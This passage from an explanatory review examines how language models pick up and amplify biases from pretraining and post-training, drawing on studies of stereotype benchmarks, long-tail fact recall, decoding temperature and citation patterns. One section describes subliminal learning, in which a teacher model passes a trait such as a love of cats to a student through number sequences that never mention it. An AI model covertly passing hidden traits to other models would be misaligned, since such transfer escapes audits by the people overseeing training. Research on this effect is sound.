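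PMI is still useful for comparing a corpus with a model because it removes the effect of overall frequency. Yahia and colleagues found that PMI correlates with stereotype scores across checkpoints (see the next section).

### From a preference to a certainty

A trained model outputs probabilities, and a separate step called decoding picks the words. The simplest method draws each token at random according to its probability. Most systems let the user or developer adjust this with a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability p to

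$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares every ratio and a preference of 10 to 1 becomes 100 to 1. Greedy decoding, which is the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always picks the most probable token. If mouse and zebrafish are the only two options and each is a single token, the results are:

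| Decoding | Odds of mouse over zebrafish | Zebrafish answers expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 3.2 to 1 | 240 |
| Temperature 1 | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 27 to 1 | 36 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 100 to 1 | 10 |
| Greedy | always mouse | 0 |

The model has learned the same thing in every row. A reader could not tell the rows apart from a single answer, because "mouse" is the most likely answer in all of them. The difference shows only across many answers. With greedy decoding, a species that makes up a tenth of the relevant literature never appears.

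Once the model writes "mouse", that word becomes part of the context for every later token, so mouse strains, doses and behavioral tests become more probable too.

### Why models learn rare facts poorly

Training adjusts the model's weights thousands of times for a fact that appears in thousands of documents. A fact that appears in only three documents gets few adjustments, and those from unrelated text can easily outweigh them.

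In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each question, they counted the documents in a training corpus that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts were rough, since only about 60% of the matched documents they sampled contained relevant information.

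Retraining a model without the relevant documents lowered its accuracy, which suggests that the number of documents about a fact has a causal effect on recall. Rare facts don't seem to make harder questions, since people who could look at the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency also strongly predicts recall in other languages.

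Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the BLOOM results that a model might need a quadrillion parameters (weights) to do well on rare facts. Later studies suggest that size helps more than this estimate implies, though larger models still do worse on rare facts than on common ones.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same copy of Wikipedia. On facts whose two entities appeared together in at least 1,024 sentences, all eight models scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger models had no clear advantage. On rarer facts, accuracy fell to between 26% and 33%, and the larger version of each design always did better. Extra size therefore mostly improves accuracy on rare facts, at least in models with under half a billion parameters.

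Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked at a much wider range of sizes. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, this formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\right)$$

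P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger improves its recall about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many papers. They favor interference as the explanation. A model represents more concepts than it can keep separate, so the representations overlap, and a rare concept's weak signal gets lost among the others.

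The largest model with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the model has. The study is correlational, and the number of published works is only a proxy for what the training corpora contained.

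### Storing a fact and recalling it

A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned a fact or that it cannot retrieve what it learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as known only if the model can also answer four ordinary questions about it without that passage.

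GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without written reasoning. Rarity mattered much more for recall than for storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

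These were fairly prominent facts, and models did worse on a harder test. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts counted as unknown, meaning that at most one of eight sampled answers was correct. The share of facts reliably known in Arabic rose only from 6.5% for a 12-billion-parameter model to 12.9% for a 31-billion-parameter model in the same family. Reasoning raised the smaller model's share to 9.0%.

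Aijaz and colleagues conclude that most of this knowledge is missing, because the models rarely gave the correct answer for an unknown fact in any of the eight attempts. But they did not show the models the original passages, so some of the facts could be stored in the sense that Calderon and colleagues use. The two studies also tested different models. Together, they suggest that increasing model size adds moderately obscure facts first, and that open models of this size still cannot recall much of the world's local knowledge.

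Different models have similar gaps. For models from different families, 75–91% of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both. Much of that overlap would occur by chance when most facts are unknown, and relative to chance, the overlap in known facts was even greater. Training on similar text could explain both patterns, though Aijaz and colleagues did not examine the corpora. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that the number of documents supporting each trivia question was highly correlated between them (0.87 to 0.97). Switching to another model, or adding more of the same kind of web text, may therefore do little to improve coverage of a neglected subject.

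The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model lacking a fact often produces a fluent wrong answer instead of expressing doubt. These answers tend to consist of common material. In the test by Smith and colleagues, the small model Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" in references on all 24 topics. Eight of another model's nine political science references were the same 1971 book with different years. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) found a milder version of the problem in GPT-4.1, which could often reproduce a paper's title and first author while getting the journal or year wrong.

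Common facts can also suppress rarer ones that were in the model's training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research on this effect, called knowledge overshadowing.

### Do models amplify the bias in their corpus?

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more lopsided than its training data. For an occupation where women appear in T percent of the training images and G percent of the generated ones, a common measure is

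$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

If 25% of the training images of engineers show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, A is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the loss argument that training pulls a model toward the frequencies in its data.

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that most of the apparent amplification of gender bias came from a bad comparison. They studied Stable Diffusion's images of 62 occupations. Compared with all training images whose captions named the occupation, the generated images amplified gender bias by an average of 12.57 points. But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic", did not mention gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Caption writers also mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job, noting it for 68% of female mechanics and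 30% of male ones.

This reporting bias changes what a model should produce when a prompt does not mention gender. Suppose women made up 25 of every 100 training images of mechanics. At those labelling rates, 8 images of women and about 52 of men would have captions that do not mention gender, so women would make up only 13% of the images with such captions. A model that learned the data perfectly would show women in 13% of its images for a prompt that does not mention gender, and would appear to amplify the bias in its training images.

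Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer. The amplification fell to 8.66 points when they left out captions that mention gender, and to 4.35 when they also kept only the captions most similar to the prompts. Very little remained when they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

*How far can bias go?* (2024) provides evidence of amplification in text models too. It reports that the base version of OLMo 7B underrepresented women in various occupations even more than its training corpus did, and that the effect was weaker after instruction tuning. However, the study compares how often words for women and occupations occur together in the corpus with what the model writes when prompted. Writers may mention gender selectively in text as well as in captions, so part of this amplification could have the same explanation.

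*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Google models in several ways, and found that the test method affected the gender balance of the answers more than the choice of model did.

Decoding at a temperature below 1 always amplifies some imbalances in a model's predictions, because it shifts probability toward the likeliest words. A fair test of whether training adds more amplification would compare outputs at a temperature of 1 with training passages that resemble the prompts. Even if such a test shows little amplification, users may still get lopsided answers, because their questions are usually as plain as the researchers' prompts and they often use models at low temperatures.

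### What frequency does not explain

Models sometimes correctly answer questions about facts that the corpus never seems to state. On multiple-choice questions where random guessing would get only a few percent, the curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their results gives an accuracy of about 12% for facts whose two entities never share a sentence. The corpus probably does state some of these facts, but a simple search misses sentences that use "she" instead of a name. Other correct answers may be educated guesses, such as that someone with a Portuguese name was born in Portugal. *Under the Influence* (2026), by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, also reports that removing the sentences that support a fact reduced accuracy on Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

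The number of possible answers also matters. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that models did very well at naming the continent a place is on, partly because there were only six possible answers.

Co-occurrence counts also ignore direction. The same number of sentences mention both Oasis and the club where the band first played, whichever one a question asks for. Yet models tend to do worse when a question reverses the order in the source text. Calderon and colleagues found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models seem to have learned the link but have trouble producing it in reverse.

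Recall even depends on practice with other facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models learned new capital cities from plain statements. Models that had earlier seen other facts in question-like forms were better at retrieving the new capitals, because they had learned how to respond to such questions. This was true even when the earlier material paired every country with the wrong capital.

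Finally, post-training can shift a model's bias away from the pattern in its pretraining corpus. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) prompted OLMo 3 checkpoints to write stories about people with given occupations. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely to make the character a woman, and for most occupations the share of women exceeded the share in the US workforce. In the data for the first stage, words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, a difference the paper describes as too small to explain the change.

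## Which stage of training a bias comes from

A developer who wants to remove a bias needs to know which stage of training produced it, because post-training costs far less to repeat than pretraining. The answer depends on what researchers measure. A preference for stereotyped sentences appears early in pretraining and hardly changes afterwards. But post-training shifted the gender balance of OLMo 3's stories, and some errors of judgement barely appear before post-training.

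### Stereotypes across 780 checkpoints

Yahia and colleagues ran stereotype benchmarks on more than 780 checkpoints. Their main models were OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters) and Pythia 1B, an older open model. The OLMo 2 checkpoints cover pretraining, a short second stage called mid-training, and every step of post-training, while Pythia's cover only pretraining.

The study used a revised English version of CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 sentence pairs covering ten kinds of bias, and 2,106 pairs from StereoSet covering four kinds. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. The study also tried the question-answering benchmark BBQ, but early training checkpoints often gave no valid answer or kept choosing the same letter.

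These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B:

| Point in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| Pretraining step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% |
| Pretraining step 130,000 (6.8%) | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% |
| After imitating sample answers | 59.1% |
| After preference training | 59.9% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues define the acquisition of bias as the period when the score rises most sharply, which for this model is the first 6.8% of pretraining. By step 10,000, before that period ended, the score had risen almost two-thirds of the way to its level at the end of pretraining.

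The starting scores show that 50% is not a neutral point on this test. An untrained model has learned nothing about any group, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion, probably because of incidental features of the sentences, such as their length. By the end of pretraining the religion score had risen to 43%, which still counts as anti-stereotyped even though the model had moved a long way toward the stereotypes.

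The bias scores rose as the model learned to predict ordinary text. Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. This is weak evidence that bias and language prediction are linked, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate.

A comparison with the corpus is more informative. For each pair, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the group word appeared within 40 words of each loaded word in a sample of the model's own pretraining text. They then took the difference in PMI:

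$$\Delta_{\text{PMI}} = \text{PMI}(\text{Italy}, \text{lazy}) - \text{PMI}(\text{Italy}, \text{diligent})$$

A positive value means the corpus links Italy more closely with "lazy". At each checkpoint, they correlated these differences with the model's preferences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and significant for OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2, it stayed fairly stable through post-training.

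Models therefore tend to prefer the stereotype in the same pairs where the corpus favors it, as the argument about training loss predicts. This correlation doesn't prove that the counted co-occurrences caused the preferences, because Yahia and colleagues did not remove the passages containing them and retrain the models.

### Ten seeds and 25 corpora

Pretraining also involves chance. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Overall scores varied little, from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

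Scores for individual kinds of bias varied more. For physical appearance they ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, but this category has only 72 pairs, so the spread of 19.4 percentage points amounts to 14 pairs. If all ten seeds had the same underlying score of 57%, chance alone would typically spread their results over about 18 points. The observed spread therefore reflects noise in a small category more than differences between seeds in bias about looks. The seed with the most neutral score also differed between the two benchmarks, so developers cannot rely on choosing a good seed.

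To study the effect of the corpus, Yahia and colleagues used 25 models with a billion parameters each, trained in the same way on different data. Some of the data mixed two corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The 75% mixture scores higher than either corpus alone, and Yahia and colleagues conclude that mixing has a non-monotonic effect. However, each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, and each mixture had only one seed, so the peak could be due to chance.

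Filtering had a clearer effect. When the training data included only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, as ranked by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%. That drop is nearly twice the full range across seeds, and the margins of error do not overlap. The StereoSet score fell by only two points, which is within the margin of error. Since only the data differed, this is fairly good evidence that the choice of pretraining text can change a stereotype score. It doesn't show that the filtered corpus is fairer, since the same classifier sharply reduces the share of African American Language.

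Other changes to the data had inconsistent effects. Changing the quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

### What post-training changes inside the model

A stable score could hide a change in how the model arrives at it. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The test involves three runs of each sentence:

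1. In the clean run, the researchers record the activations as the model reads a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", which weakens the model's preference between "lazy" and "diligent".
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the clean run.

With preference measured by the log-probability difference (LPD), the share of the lost preference that the patch recovers is

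$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

NIE stands for normalized indirect effect. For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the noise reduced the LPD from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the group word's first-layer activation reversed 70% of that drop.

Researchers tested the effect of post-training by copying activations from a model saved before post-training into the finished assistant, and vice versa. If post-training had changed how the model represents the group, the copied activations should work less well than the model's own. In OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, they worked about equally well. At the group word in the first layer, the NIE differed by at most 0.024, and no difference was statistically significant.

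The strength of the preferences changed somewhat more. Across the three models and three kinds of bias (gender, race and profession), post-training changed the LPD by between −8.9% and +14.1%. Only three of the nine changes were clearly different from zero, and all three were increases.

Post-training hardly changed these models' weights, which makes the patching result less surprising. The median similarity between corresponding weight matrices was at least 0.987, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But a small change in weights can turn a model that continues text into an assistant, so it might also change what the assistant writes in an answer. The test would miss such a change because it compares the probabilities of two fixed sentences.

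The results also point to a problem with the benchmark. After the group word was corrupted with noise, 60% of OLMo 2 1B's measured gender preference remained. The noise may not have erased the word completely, but part of the remaining preference probably comes from differences between the two sentences that are unrelated to the group.

### Swapping the instruction data

Another way to separate the stages is to give different base models the same post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study 32 human-like errors of judgement. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with sample answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, producing twelve models. Developers had originally trained OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan.

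Each test compares a neutral question with one likely to cause a mistake. In the test for anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number mentioned), the neutral version asks what share of a resource to allocate. The other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's.

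The swap is easiest to see in belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. These are the scores for logically valid arguments:

| Base model | Before training on instructions | After Tulu-2 (three seeds) | After Flan (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

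All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they were trained on. Most results were less consistent. Three T5 models trained on Flan, differing only in random seed, scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favoring one's own group, although all three scored 51% on a general knowledge test.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then grouped the points by base model or by instruction dataset and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping:

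$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score compares each model's average distance to the other models in its group with its average distance to the models in the other group. The average score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer together than models with different bases, while models with the same instruction data were 4% closer together than models with different instruction data.

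The result supports the view that pretraining is the stronger influence, but the models group only loosely even by base model. The instruction training also used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This might increase the base model's influence, so Itzhak and colleagues checked six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and these too grouped by base model.

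"Pretraining" here covers model size and architecture as well as the corpus. OLMo and T5 differ in all three, and any of them could make their biases differ.

### Biases that appear or reverse in post-training

Before instruction tuning, OLMo and T5 both had belief-bias scores close to zero. In the original developers' finished versions, the score for valid arguments was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. The bias therefore became visible only in post-training.

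Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and post-training brings out. They assume in their causal diagram that this bias exists. Post-training might instead create the bias, with the base model influencing its direction. The swap experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A score near zero may also just mean that a base model is bad at answering questions. Either way, a developer who tested only the base model would have missed the bias.

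The OLMo results also show that the choice of test matters. Sentence-pair scores for OLMo 2 1B hardly changed during post-training, while the share of women in OLMo 3's stories rose at every stage. These are different generations of the model, but both results could be true of one model, because a model can keep its preference between two given sentences while changing whom it writes about when asked for a story.

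Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, reported a similar reversal in commercial models. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of schoolchildren, one with a feminine stereotype and one with a masculine one, and asked the model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Each sentence went to the model ten times. They then measured how far the answers were from the stereotype, on a scale from 0 (always matching) to 1 (always the opposite):

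| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |

The models almost always attributed feminine sentences to girls, but they often attributed masculine sentences to girls too. When the sentence was about a child who wanted to be a firefighter, GPT-3.5 made the child a girl all ten times, while GPT-4o never did.

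In further experiments, GPT-4 rated how acceptable various acts would be to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 to 7. It gave harassing a woman the lowest rating all 50 times, while harassing a man averaged 3.34. Abuse averaged 1 for a woman and 4.2 for a man. For torture, which is worse, the difference between male and female victims was small and not significant. In a more detailed story, a woman's violence against a man averaged 6.40 and a man's violence against a woman averaged 1.75. When Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank the acts directly, the victim's gender made no difference.

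They attribute these patterns to post-training, arguing that human raters and developers have paid more attention to including women in male-dominated roles than to including men in female-dominated ones, and more to violence against women than to violence against men. As evidence, they point out that people do not usually judge harassment to be worse than killing, so ordinary text should not teach a model to do so. GPT-3.5's explanations for choosing a girl also sometimes mentioned "diversity".

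The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Fulgu and Capraro did not test a base model, and a model's account of its own answer is poor evidence of what caused it. The first set of results also has a simpler interpretation, which is that the models leaned toward girls whatever the sentence said. Such a lean would match the feminine stereotypes and contradict the masculine ones. For example, all three models usually described the child as a girl when the child's favorite color was blue. The OLMo 3 stories suggest that post-training can produce such a lean, but they don't show that it did in GPT-4.

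It is hard to check whether a bias came from human raters. *BA-DPO* (2026), which studies how models absorb raters' biases, reports that no known public preference dataset both identifies its annotators and has responses with markers of gender or race. It instead simulates annotators with planted biases and starts from a model that uses each group of names equally often, so any imbalance in the trained model must come from preference training.

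### Why people's preferences favor typical answers

Raters can also strengthen a bias without holding any view on the subject. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, and that preference training turns this into a narrower range of answers. To test the first claim, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They measured typicality as the probability a base model assigned to the text. Typicality had a clearly positive effect on helpfulness ratings, with a weight of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

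Equal correctness does not mean equal quality, though. A typical answer may also be clearer, in which case a higher rating would be reasonable.

Suppose the reward that a model receives for answer y is its true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

where π_base(y) is the base model's probability for the answer. Preference training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the base model. The best solution is known to be proportional to π_base(y) multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). Inserting the reward gives

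$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. Suppose the base model prefers mice to zebrafish by 10 to 1 and α equals β. The exponent is then 2, and the preference becomes 100 to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have the same effect, but here training has built it into the model. This can happen even if neither the raters nor the developers favor mice. Pretraining creates the preference and post-training strengthens it, so the bias comes from both stages.

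The formula doesn't predict how much a real model will narrow. The measured weights use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be substituted directly for α.

Other work also points to preference training but disagrees about the mechanism. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the bias to the penalty itself, which it says makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which imitating sample answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. For 40–79% of the questions on one benchmark, all the answers sampled for a given question after preference training had the same meaning.

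Much of the variety remains in the weights. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of it by asking the model for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting and restored about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. If scientific defaults behave the same way, a model that always proposes mice might still name zebrafish when a user asks for five options.

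### Biases passed on through model-written text

The stages are harder to separate when a model learns from text that another model wrote, as Olmo 3 did in its second stage of training. If an assistant writes stories in which most surgeons are women, or research plans that mostly use mice, a new model trained on them can learn the same tendency. A bias from one model's post-training can then enter another model before its own post-training begins. An audit of the text can, in principle, find the bias by counting how many of the surgeons are women or how many of the plans use mice.

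Counting would not find every bias. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that do not mention it. In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

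In the original experiments, the effect did not pass between models that started from different weights. The theoretical explanation also assumes a shared starting point. In simplified form, let the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let δ be a small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

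$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step cannot move the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's change, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the guarantee would not hold.

Later studies disagree about whether a shared base model is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the student needs nearly the same internal structure to connect a pattern in the numbers with the same trait. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training corpus, size or architecture. It also found that the effect does not require LoRA, contrary to what the title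 of the earlier paper suggests. A shared base model therefore seems helpful for transfer but not strictly necessary.

So far these experiments have mostly tested planted traits, such as a love of cats, and don't show how often scientific or social biases spread this way during ordinary development. The visible route needs no special conditions, so it probably matters more when a developer trains on text from another company's model.

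### Frontier models and scientific defaults

The largest model that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and their seed and patching experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion. Itzhak and colleagues' largest model had 11 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro is more than a hundred times larger than any of these. Leading models may also get much more post-training than OLMo 2, so the stability of OLMo 2's scores is weak evidence about them.

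Some findings probably carry over to large models, which also learn by predicting text. Nothing suggests that large models would ignore common associations until late in pretraining. The claim that post-training changes little is less certain. Apsel and Jones found that written reasoning, which post-training develops, sharply cut Claude Opus 4.1's score on the word-association test. A comparison of two fixed sentences would not detect an effect of that size.

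These results are even harder to extend to scientific defaults. Developers train assistants to avoid social stereotypes, but they have little reason to discourage a preference for mice. Post-training may therefore leave scientific defaults unchanged or, if raters favor typical answers, strengthen them. Models also probably learn associations with many gene and species names later in pretraining, because these names are rare, whereas the common words in stereotype benchmarks appear early and often in training.

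No published study seems to follow a scientific default through training, apart from a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models on null hypotheses, which a later section covers. The open checkpoints would make such a study possible. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same unfinished sentences, such as "To study this gene, we generated knockout", and record the probabilities of different species. From the first stage of post-training onward, they could also ask the model for full research proposals and count the species it chooses. If the probabilities stayed the same while the proposals became less varied, post-training would be narrowing a preference the model had learned in pretraining.

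## Which papers and researchers models favour

Citations make a scientific default easy to measure, because researchers can compare a model's reference list with the one a paper's human authors wrote. Human lists already favour well-known papers, which attract new citations partly because they are well known. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968. Models that cite from memory favour famous papers even more than people do. Models from different companies favour many of the same papers even when they choose from a supplied list that hides the real authors and citation counts.

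### Citations from memory

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, without using a search tool. About 43% of the 275,000 suggestions matched a record in a large bibliographic database. Of these real references, about 90% were in the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. The share in the top 1% was more than twice as high as in the papers' original reference lists.

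Part of this gap could come from the database check. A model reproduces a famous title more accurately than an obscure one, so the references that pass the check will tend to be famous. Niimi measured this effect with 100 references from GPT-4.1. Among those that matched a real paper, the accuracy of the bibliographic details correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. For papers with more than about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced most of these details almost word for word.

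Algaba and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation. For each paper, they compared the references the model got right with the same number of references from the human list, choosing the most cited. The model's references still had more citations. But this does not show that the model favours famous papers over others it has memorised, because a model that had memorised only the famous papers on a topic would produce the same list.

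An earlier study by the same group supports the role of memory. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers that appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, then asked models to fill them in. The existing papers GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the papers humans had cited, and the bias remained after controlling for year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4 tended to invent a reference where the human authors had cited a less popular paper.

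The models do more than reproduce existing reference lists. In the larger study, the titles of GPT-4o's real references matched a paper's topic about as well as those of the human references did, even though only 9% of GPT-4o's real references appeared in that paper's list. GPT-4o also favored short titles, small teams and prestigious journals.

Findings conflict on the age of the papers models suggest. GPT-4o's suggestions were more recent overall than the human references, but only because of the invented ones; the real ones had the same median year as the human list. In the earlier study by Algaba and colleagues, GPT-4's suggestions were older than the human references. That study covered only machine learning and asked models to fill in missing citations, while the larger GPT-4o study covered many fields and supplied abstracts, which may explain the difference.

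### The tilt toward free papers

Models also mostly cite papers that anyone can read for free. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models in four fields against three databases. Between 77% and 92% of each model's confirmed citations were open access, compared with typically 50% to 55% of published literature. The confirmed papers had median citation counts between 359 and about 1,130, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100.

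The make-up of training text is a likely explanation, since corpora such as Ai2's include a paywalled paper only if someone has posted a free copy. In the audit, GPT-5 mini had both the lowest rate of unconfirmed references (11%) and the highest open-access share. This is consistent with the idea that models cite accurately in areas their training text covers widely, though Naser notes that the correlation does not establish a cause.

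The size of the tilt is less certain than its direction. Naser gives no source for the 50% to 55% figure, which is not specific to the four fields. Highly cited papers may also be open access more often than others, so a better baseline would be the open-access share of equally cited papers in the same field.

The totals may also mix two tasks. Some prompts asked the model to recall papers from memory, while others asked it to pick five from a supplied list. Naser's pipeline failed to confirm 42% of citations overall, but 74% when prompts asked for recent work and 55% when they asked for foundational work. Because the overall figure is lower than both, it must include other citations, most likely the picks from supplied lists. The open-access shares may therefore partly reflect the lists that Naser supplied.

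### Choosing ten papers from thirty

An experiment that gives a model the papers to choose from can separate its preferences from its memory. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations at the time, which excluded both obscure and classic work. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts.

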